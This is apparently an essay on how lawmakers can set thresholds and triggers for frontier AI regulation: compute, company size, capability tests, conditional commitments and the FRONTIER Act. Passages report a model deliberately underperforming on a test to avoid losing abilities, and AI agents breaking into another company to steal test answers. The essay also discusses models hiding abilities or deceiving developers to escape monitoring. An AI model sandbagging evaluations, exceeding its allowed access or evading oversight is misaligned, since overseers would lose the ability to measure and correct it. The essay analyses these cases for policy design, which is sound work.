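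Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used for the largest model so far. By their median forecast, it would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, but it wouldn't track danger very well, because a model that can shut down a hospital's computers remains just as dangerous after another company trains a much larger one.

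### Cheaper training

A fixed threshold also misses more models over time, because developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that better algorithms make a given amount of computation 2.8 times as effective each year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of three. At that rate, a model as capable as one that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would fall below even the European threshold by 2028.

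They also argue that adding computation improves models less and less. They use a formula that other researchers fitted to earlier models, L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7, where C is training computation in FLOP and L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Under this formula, going from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.125, while going from 10^25 to 10^26 lowers it by only about 0.043, and no amount of computation lowers it below 1.7.

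Gundlach and colleagues then compare a leading developer, whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every model. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The leader pulls ahead at first, but under the paper's main assumptions the gap in loss peaks after a little over three years, then shrinks as both approach the same minimum loss. With an older estimate of how loss depends on computation, the gap peaks after about ten years.

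If they are right, models on either side of a compute threshold will eventually have similar abilities, and the threshold will no longer identify the dangerous ones. Their evidence is mixed. On a test of general knowledge, the gap between models sold at a fixed low price and the best model narrowed quickly. When they compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow.

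The leader's advantage also lasts longer on tasks that need several correct steps in a row, as serious cyberattacks usually do. The theory is about models that learn to imitate human text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for models that learn from trial and error or from AI-generated data, which developers now use heavily.

### Abilities added after training

A threshold based on training also leaves out whatever people add to a model later. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements "non-model gains" and describe three main types:

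- **Inference gain** comes from using more computation while the model works on an answer. With one such method, a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
- **Systems gain** comes from tools and software built around the model. Google's Big Sleep, which gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its type to discover a previously unknown security flaw.
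- **Asset gain** comes from something the developer never had, such as a government's secret list of software flaws. In one earlier study, specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training computation.

In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate hacking system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The amount of computation used to train the model was the same for this group as for any other user.

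Most of the impressive examples of such gains, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, so the model still limits what the additions can achieve. Goemans and colleagues accept this, but reply that more people can reach a dangerous level of capability as cheap models improve, even if the best systems stay with the largest developers. They want other kinds of rules to supplement rules about models. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which might welcome sharing responsibility with the companies that build products on its models.

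A compute threshold will probably cover the first model with a given dangerous ability but miss many later models that reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose the first model takes 10^27 FLOP to train and the compute needed to match it falls 2.8-fold a year. Developers could build an equivalent model under California's threshold after about 2.2 years, and under Europe's after about 4.5. Europe's lower threshold gives longer protection, but it also covers roughly twice as many models in Kumar and Manning's forecast.

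Developers can speed this up to avoid a law. They can train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, a technique called distillation, or train a model less and let it spend longer on each answer.

### The developer's size

Lawmakers can also assign duties based on the company instead of the model. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal mainly for the US federal government, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory that sells nothing. Anthropic earns many times the revenue threshold, so the proposal would cover it and its main competitors, but not most start-ups.

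Financial thresholds become outdated as the market grows. Anthropic would adjust the revenue figure for inflation and have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. If the agency left the figure unchanged, a company that earns $70 million and doubles its sales every year would pass $500 million within three years, even if it had made nothing more dangerous in that time. A small company could also train a dangerous model cheaply and stay far below either financial threshold.

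The best argument for regulating companies is that much of the risk depends on how they behave. A company decides who can use an unfinished model, how long to test it and whether a worried engineer can stop a release. Goemans and colleagues, who trace the idea of regulating companies to a 2025 paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, suggest that a company-wide policy could require another review whenever staff let a model use much more computation to reason or connect it to a powerful new set of tools.

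A duty on the company also carries over from one model to the next, so legislators don't have to predict what the next one will look like. And it can apply before a model is released. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were still in internal testing, so a rule that applied only from release would not have covered them.

Regulating companies works badly when no single company is responsible. Anyone can download and change the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and whoever adds a dangerous capability may have no connection to the developer. Goemans and colleagues also warn that licences can protect established companies from competition, and that company-wide duties can become a box-ticking exercise.

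A large developer might try to escape a size test by moving its riskiest work to a small subsidiary. SB 53, which puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, addresses this by counting affiliates' revenue toward that total. But no way of counting revenue would catch a small independent developer that builds a dangerous model. Anthropic acknowledges that the computation needed for such a model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later.

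### Tested capability

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 used a capability threshold, though only for cyberattack. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order gave agencies 60 days to create classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It did not mention training computation or company size. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence, decides which models qualify.

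The order also told officials to design a voluntary review with three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

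The 30 days come before the partners get access, so the delay before public release could be longer. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that the order did not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners' early access would last. The order ruled out using these provisions to require licences for new models.

That clause was part of a compromise. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, some officials wanted a compulsory review, but David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still had influence there, secured a voluntary one and a shorter testing period. Trump had cancelled a stricter version of the order more than a week earlier, saying it could hurt American competitiveness.

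A capability test has a big advantage over a compute threshold because it applies regardless of how the developer achieved the result. It can cover an efficient small model, or an ordinary model with unusually good tools if the testers use those tools. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a government benchmark is a sturdier basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order, and could later support a compulsory regime.

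Officials still have to keep the tests up to date. METR had already found its tasks too easy to measure an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reliably. A fixed pass mark, like a fixed compute threshold, can also cover more and more models over time. If officials set it at the level of the best hacking model of 2026, most new general-purpose models might pass it by 2029. Passing would still indicate a real ability, but the government would have to review a great many models or decide that better defences had made the ability less dangerous.

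Testing also comes too late to help a government decide which developers must protect a model from theft during training, because there is no finished model to test. A model that performs poorly in tests may still be harmful, since attackers may find better tools or use more computation than the testers did. Goemans and colleagues recommend measuring what a realistic attacker with a given budget and amount of time could get the model to do.

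Keeping the tests secret stops developers from training models to pass or fail them, but it also makes it hard for developers to tell in advance whether they will need a review. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold was classified too, and that companies wanted to know early whether their unfinished models were likely to be covered.

### How the voluntary review has worked so far

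Ten days after Trump signed the order, and three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the decision to concerns about technologies essential to national security and a disagreement over a possible way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic has since released newer versions.

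OpenAI then accepted restrictions on GPT-5.6, releasing it on 26 June only to a small group of organisations. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis company RANE, reports that the federal government had vetted the organisations and that OpenAI did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

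The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these events turned a voluntary review into a licence in all but name. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, often criticises Trump, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its description fits the launch of GPT-5.6 fairly well, since OpenAI waited for permission that no statute required. Companies may also have a more ordinary reason to cooperate, which is access to government work. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, that developers who stayed out might be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts.

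Officials completed the framework for the review in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the 30 days, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The government would then test something very close to the final product, but the developer would have little time to fix a serious problem.

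The framework leaves out open models. A developer could therefore avoid the review by publishing a powerful model's parameters, and nobody could then recall the model. Smaller laboratories, however, fear that the exclusion will lead customers to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that the review could miss models if major developers declined to take part or officials wrote narrow criteria. Outsiders still can't tell how serious these gaps are because the framework had not been published as of 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

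### Described traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban AI systems that have certain capabilities. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, gives two definitions of superintelligence. One covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in many fields, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

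The bill would also ban systems that have not reached that level but show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six it lists include circumventing restrictions to hack into computers and the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The bill would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including for use inside a company. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

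In November 2026, Del Schlangen objected in the libertarian magazine Reason that existing AI has some of these traits. His main evidence was the sponsors' press release for the bill, which said that today's models could hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen argued that people might disagree about whether AI "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also covers AI that simply automates it. By the sponsors' own account, a bill presented as a ban on superintelligence would outlaw models that leading companies already use.

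Two months before Schlangen's article, the sponsors argued that current AI is already out of control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, cites incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked into other companies' computers. Casar said that Congress should "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control". The sponsors also proposed an agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so they may expect developers to repair some existing models instead of destroying them.

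This is a reasonable argument for covering some current AI, but it doesn't justify the bill's wording. The bill separately pauses advanced development until a regulator is ready, so Congress could stop the leading developers for a time without the list of precursors. The phrase "could lead to" is also extremely broad, since a good programming assistant speeds up AI research, and so might software that helps engineers design better chips.

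Schlangen focused on the precursors, but the main definition has a similar problem. It includes AI that only matches people across many tasks, although "superintelligence" usually means something far beyond human ability. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A prosecutor could cite his statement as evidence that the definition covers the model.

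A legal definition based on a system's traits doesn't become obsolete when training gets cheaper. If it includes systems that can easily be modified to have those traits, it also covers tools and extra training that people add later, which compute thresholds mostly miss. But as AI improves, the same definition will cover more ordinary products. In three years, a ban on any system that can automate AI research might apply to most coding software.

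Developers could try to avoid such a law by not testing for the forbidden traits. Schlangen criticised the bill for punishing reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which is a serious concern because violators could go to prison. But punishing only intentional violations would give companies a reason not to test their models.

### Combining the tests

Most actual rules combine several of these measures, and the models they cover depend heavily on whether the drafters join the measures with "and" or "or". Suppose a compute threshold and a size test each catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly catch 20% of harmless ones, and that their errors are unrelated. A rule that requires a model to meet both tests would catch 64% of dangerous models and 4% of harmless ones, while a rule that requires only one would catch 96% of dangerous models and 36% of harmless ones.

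| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Either test alone | 80% | 20% |
| Both tests required | 64% | 4% |
| One test is enough | 96% | 36% |

*An invented example. The percentages are not estimates for any real law.*

Anthropic's framework and the heavier duties in SB 53 apply only when both the model and the company are large. This protects small developers but misses more of the dangerous models. Under the EU AI Act, the stricter duties apply if a model meets the threshold or the Commission decides they should, so the Act can cover a particular small model without covering all small models.

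Large companies tend to train large models, so the errors of a company-size test and a compute threshold are related in practice. Adding a company-size test to a compute threshold therefore helps less than the table suggests. Adding a capability test helps more, since it can identify efficient models that the threshold misses. A compute threshold and a capability test also work well in sequence. Lawmakers can use the threshold to decide who must protect a model during training and test it afterwards, then use the test results to decide what the developer must do before release.

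### A hypothetical model from 2028

In 2028, a start-up might train a closed model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and find that it is excellent at breaking into computer networks. This hypothetical company earns $60 million a year and spends $200 million on research. At 10^17 operations per dollar, the price Gundlach and colleagues assume, the training run would cost about $50 million, and better chips would probably make it cheaper by then. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, the model is roughly equivalent to one trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, which would have been above the threshold in SB 53, the law California passed that year.

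| Rule | Would it cover the model? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not automatically | Half the compute threshold, but the Commission could designate it |
| SB 53 | No | A twentieth of the compute threshold |
| Anthropic's framework | No | Too little computation, revenue and research spending |
| June 2026 executive order | Perhaps | It could pass the classified cyber threshold, but the start-up can decline the review |
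| Sanders-Casar bill | Almost certainly | Hacking past restrictions is a listed trait, so the model would be illegal |

*How each rule would apply if nobody changed it before 2028.*

The rules most likely to apply to this model are a review that the start-up can refuse and a ban that would also cover many existing products. If the start-up published the model's parameters, the reported version of the executive order's framework would exclude the model. Anyone who downloaded the model could be committing a crime under the Sanders-Casar bill.

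If a company the size of OpenAI trained the same model, SB 53 would still not count it as a frontier model, but the company's larger models would bring the company under Anthropic's framework. The framework would require a risk report at least every six months on all the models the company offers to customers, including this one. A rule about companies can therefore cover a small model, but only if its developer is large.

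A law could catch the start-up's model by requiring a short, standard hacking test for every model above a much lower line, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, and imposing further duties only on developers whose models did well. The test would have to be cheap, because it would apply to even more models than the European threshold does. Officials would also need to repeat it on a sample of models, in case developers ran it half-heartedly. The approach suits hacking better than biological weapons, because a computer can't mark laboratory work.

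## How can duties start when a capability arrives, and who may change them?

Under a conditional rule, duties begin only when a stated trigger occurs, so lawmakers do not have to guess when a dangerous ability will arrive. They still have to choose the trigger, find someone to test for it, and leave developers enough time between the warning and the danger to build safeguards. They also have to decide who may rewrite the rule if AI develops unexpectedly.

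### The parts of a conditional rule

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes commitments in which a developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X. If necessary, the developer delays deployment until the safeguards are in place, a condition Karnofsky (2024) repeated in a paper that December. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that customers can't easily get that help from it. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, which had already adopted a policy of this kind.

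That policy, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023 and shows what a working rule has to specify.

| Part of the rule | Anthropic's 2023 policy |
|---|---|
| Capability | Much more help with catastrophic misuse than a search engine or textbook gives, or early signs of autonomy |
| Test | Trials of dangerous tasks, such as steps towards a biological weapon |
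| Tester | Anthropic, with help from outside experts |
| Frequency | After every fourfold rise in effective computation, and every three months |
| Safety margin | A warning level about a factor of six in effective computation below the dangerous level |
| Duty | Stronger security and protection against misuse, and a pause if these were not ready |

Effective computation is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Epoch AI's estimates imply that it grows 12 to 15 times a year, so a sixfold margin lasts about eight months. But a model may cross the warning level the day after a test, and nobody will notice until the next one. The notice a developer can count on is therefore the length of the margin minus the time between tests:

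notice = ln(m) / ln(g) − t

If effective computation grows 15-fold a year, a sixfold safety margin lasts about eight months. Testing every three months then guarantees about five months' notice, and testing every six months guarantees about two. If growth doubled to 30-fold a year, the same margin would last a little over six months, and a six-monthly test might give almost no warning.

In five months, a company can add a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but it probably can't rebuild its computer security to protect against foreign spies. A conditional rule therefore reduces the need for forecasting but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to predict when the trigger will be met, early enough to start on the slowest safeguards.

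### How the companies' promises held

OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar policies, and in May 2024 leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

Some of these promises worked. Anthropic followed its policy when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies accepted the extra burden without waiting for proof that their systems were dangerous.

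The companies could also change the conditions themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Shortly before launching Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with unusual access or skill. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but a standard that a company can lower just before it applies gives outsiders little assurance.

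In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It kept a plan for its own safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk. The Next Web reported that in November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the February decision.

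Anthropic's argument is plausible, but it was just as true in 2023, when the company made the promise. It also suits a company that would lose a lot of money by stopping. The episode suggests that companies can keep to a voluntary trigger when it requires an affordable safeguard, but are much less likely to when it requires them to fall behind their competitors. A law could solve this problem, at least within one country, by binding all of them.

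*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes triggers for a pause that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as an AI system that deceives people or pretends to share its developer's aims. It argues that AI models have since met or nearly met all of them without anyone pausing. Nobody made those commitments, and a trigger written in 2020 might have been a poor one, since a laboratory demonstration of deception isn't necessarily a reason to stop all development. But the thought experiment does identify a real weakness, which is that people get used to each new ability and move the threshold to the next one.

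### What the first laws took from the companies

California and New York have made AI companies' policies legally binding but still let the companies choose the triggers. California's SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it identifies and responds to dangerous capabilities. The developer must follow that framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, works much the same way but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

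SB 53 makes a company's promise enforceable for as long as the promise lasts. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore drop a commitment to pause, as Anthropic did with its own policy, and still comply by publishing the change and explaining it. The law also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a vague promise is harder to break.

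Outside evaluation might help with this. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, describes how state legislators have repeatedly added and removed requirements for it. California added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. New York removed a similar duty after fierce opposition. Illinois kept one in SB 315, which its legislature approved in 2026.

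The European Union went further with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter must define risk tiers, at least partly by capability, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They must include a safety margin for testing errors and for improvements made after the test. They also run lighter tests at trigger points during development, which they can define by time, training computation or stage of work.

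### Forecasting as a duty

For each risk tier they define, companies that sign the Code must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other developers. They must explain their assumptions and how uncertain they are.

This puts part of Amodei's two-to-three-year argument into regulation. The people who know most about the next models must supply a date and keep revising it, so legislators don't have to write one into the law. The Commission's AI Office, which receives the frameworks, can use the dates to decide which tests to build and whom to hire, and to check whether safeguards will be ready. If a company expects to reach the next tier in 12 months but its security upgrade will take 18, the office can object a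 year before any model fails a test.

A regulator could eventually learn whose dates to trust by comparing these forecasts with what happened. Until then, it should probably assume capabilities will arrive sooner than forecast, since most forecasters have expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Companies also have a reason to give distant dates, because a near one could prompt questions about their safeguards. The Code doesn't punish an honest forecast that turns out wrong, and a company can make error less likely by giving a very wide range of dates. Outsiders may never see the estimates, because signatories need to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only where the risks require it.

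### Ways to update a rule

Even a good trigger becomes outdated, so someone must be able to change it. The main ways to do this differ in how fast they work and in who gets to decide.

| Method | Example | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | SB 53's yearly review of definitions | A recommendation each year | Legislators can ignore it |
| Delegated power | The European Commission's power to amend the AI Act's compute threshold | Parliament and member states have three months to object, or six if extended | Depends on officials wanting to act |
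| Technical standards | The AI Act's harmonised standards | 38 months from request to first publication | Needs agreement among many parties |
| Sunset clause | Three-year limit on overriding state laws, in a June 2026 federal draft | Automatic | Good rules can expire as well as bad ones |
| Licensed private evaluators | The federal FRONTIER Act | A report at least every six months | Developers choose their evaluator |

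A review has little effect unless the reviewer can act on it. Anthropic proposes that a government agency review coverage every year, with input from industry, academia and civil society. The agency might also update detailed guidance by making rules. This would be much quicker than returning to Congress every time, but to change binding rules, American agencies usually have to publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons for the final version.

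That process can take years. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 required an agency to define which cyberattacks companies must report. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of a regulatory proposal by OpenAI, says the definition was still not settled four years later. Khan still defends public consultation, arguing that it lets companies plan for changes and makes it harder for them to influence officials unseen.

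A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This suits rules based on uncertain forecasts because the burden falls on people who want to keep them. But opponents can end a useful rule just by blocking its renewal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June 2026 draft applied the time limit to preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. The states would have regained their powers after three years if Congress did nothing. This kind of expiry date gives companies that want a single national law a reason to help Congress write a better one.

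### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, replaced that draft in July with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. It combines most of these methods, although it has no sunset clause. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to report on new models and serious incidents. Two higher tiers would have more duties:

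- **Large developers**, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it.
- **Very large developers**, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their safety practices are good enough.

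Unlike a verifier, an auditor could approve a company that faithfully follows a useless framework.

Under the bill, verifiers would ask whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The bill doesn't list the dangerous abilities that trigger each safeguard, so a verifier can apply this standard to an ability nobody had thought of in 2026. But the standard also allows a more useful model to carry more risk. A company that persuaded its verifier that a model would cure several diseases might be allowed weaker safeguards than the maker of a less useful but equally dangerous model.

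Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, considers this flexibility the bill's greatest strength. He argues that technical standards written into the statute would soon be wrong, while private verifiers can keep their methods current and attract top experts, including former engineers at major AI companies. The bill requires the government to revoke a verifier's licence if technology makes its methods obsolete.

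King also expects competition to improve quality, because no developer wants a slow, incompetent or expensive verifier. But developers may prefer a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the industry, and they would lose their licence if they approved inadequate safeguards. However, it protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless someone can prove wilful misconduct. With only a few verifiers available, officials might also hesitate to close one.

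Anthropic's framework suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, which would weaken evaluators' incentive to be lenient. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so the government might do the assessments faster and more independently itself.

The bill would allow its thresholds to be raised but never lowered, which is a serious flaw. The Commerce Department's new Under Secretary for AI Security would have to review them at least every two years and consider improvements in algorithms, yet those improvements are mainly a reason to lower the compute threshold. As training comes to need less compute, dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and no official could extend the law to cover them. King wants the threshold to move in both directions, and would also cover any model that does well enough on official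 tests of dangerous capabilities.

The strongest duties would also start late. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after officials licensed the first suitable one. Even if officials issued that licence on the day the rules were due, developers would have until about 18 months after enactment to hire a verifier. If the bill had become law in July 2026, the first compulsory verification might have started in early 2028. The bill would therefore, in effect, have regulated models roughly two years away.

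The FRONTIER Act has not become law. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

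### Who stops the regulator?

An official who can change a rule quickly can also misuse that power. A president's appointees might delay the models of a company that had criticised the president, or exempt a donor. Khan warns that an agency which keeps updating its own standards stays open to influence from whoever understands the technology best, usually the companies it regulates. The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 show that the government can act suddenly even without a law written for AI. Anthropic had published its proposals for limiting such powers two days earlier.

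OpenAI responded in its own proposal that month by giving the regulator less power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models, would have to examine frontier models before release but could not block them. CAISI would then have little power to abuse, but nobody could stop the release of a model that failed the examination.

Anthropic would allow the government to block a model and offers legislators several ways to restrain that power:

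- **Court enforcement.** The agency would have to sue for a remedy instead of imposing one. In an emergency it might act first, but its order would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set time.
- **Limited grounds.** The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe. Its own opinion of the risk would not be enough.
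- **Equal treatment and judicial review.** The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could challenge its decisions in a fast-track court process.

All of these safeguards would make political abuse harder, but limiting the agency's grounds for action would reduce safety the most. If the developer and its evaluator both missed a danger that government experts had found, the agency might have to wait until someone else agreed with it. Anthropic would be subject to these powers and benefits from limits on them, but the limits would also benefit the public if officials tried to use the powers to punish disfavoured companies. Court enforcement seems the better safeguard, because a judge can consider evidence from any source and act within days in an emergency.

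The FRONTIER Act relies more on time limits. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within another 30 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on current facts. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

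A court could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but normally could not review a provisional order before the final one was issued. For up to 45 days, a developer's main appeal would be to the same department that had stopped its model. That limit reduces the damage from a mistaken order, but the delay could still hurt a company whose competitors are about to release something better.

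The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to events such as the June export controls. The limit would work only if officials admitted that such a risk was their reason. They could still cite other national security grounds, and a court would have to decide whether those were their real reasons.

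### When the trigger fires late

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An emergency order requires such a risk to be present or impending. By then an attacker may already have a copy of the model, and suspending the model on the developer's servers wouldn't disable that copy.

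The bill's reporting duties start earlier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident, including loss of control of a model, don't require any harm. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours, even though state officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold. But the Secretary might well have been unable to order OpenAI to stop, because breaking into one company to steal test answers is far from a catastrophe. The post concludes that the government could learn about many incidents but act only on large ones.

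After that attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Containment rules are a sensible response because they don't depend on detecting a dangerous model in time. A developer has to keep agents off the open internet before anyone knows what they will do there. In general, the least burdensome precautions should start well before the trigger, and only the more burdensome ones should wait for it.

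### When the model behaves differently in tests

A conditional rule can fail if a model deliberately does badly on the test that triggers it. In 2024, Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deceptive AI, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test, along with a document saying that a high score would lead developers to remove some of its abilities. The model deliberately did worse. A model that did the same on a hacking test could stay below a legal threshold while keeping the ability to hack.

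If a model may be hiding a dangerous ability, testers can train a copy of it to do well on the dangerous task, which makes hiding the ability harder. They can also give the model tests that look like ordinary work, or compare its test results with its behaviour in real use. More frequent testing doesn't solve the problem, because the model can fail every test in the same way. A wider safety margin helps if the model performs somewhat below its best, but not if it conceals the ability completely.

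Lawmakers could allow for the problem by requiring safeguards unless the developer can show that a model lacks the ability, which is close to how Anthropic treated Opus 4. Suspicious behaviour during testing would then count against releasing the model without safeguards. However, developers would sometimes restrict harmless models because they couldn't prove that the ability was absent.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't set a fixed test, so a verifier could adopt all these methods. Verifiers would have access to a developer's records, staff and systems, and would have to report within seven days if new information showed that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid. Under the bill, an incident is reportable if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. That exception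 prevents large numbers of reports about routine experiments, but the government might not learn promptly of the clearest early evidence of such deception.

### When the agency lacks staff

The effect of understaffing depends on what happens when officials miss a deadline. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model if CAISI did not finish the evaluation in time. Khan concludes that such a requirement constrains developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to test. If five companies planned to release models in the same month and CAISI could properly test only two, the other three companies could release theirs after incomplete tests. Requiring developers to wait for approval would protect the public better, but an underfunded office could then halt releases across the industry by accident.

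The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this problem by using private verifiers and setting fixed dates for several of companies' duties. Large developers would have to publish frameworks and hire auditors within a year of enactment, even if officials were late with the detailed rules. But very large developers would not need a verifier until the government had licensed one, so slow licensing would delay the bill's most demanding check indefinitely. The new office would have 180 days to write rules on frameworks, verifiers and changes to models, and to set up two reporting systems. That deadline looks very optimistic given how long officials have taken to define a reportable cyberattack.

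Meanwhile, the limits on state law would apply immediately. King thinks they would override only new state rules, leaving SB 53 in force. The wording is less clear, because it bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas the bill covers. If courts decided that this included SB 53, California's protections could disappear up to a year before the federal duty to publish a framework began. Khan warned of the same gap in OpenAI's proposal. Congress could close the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

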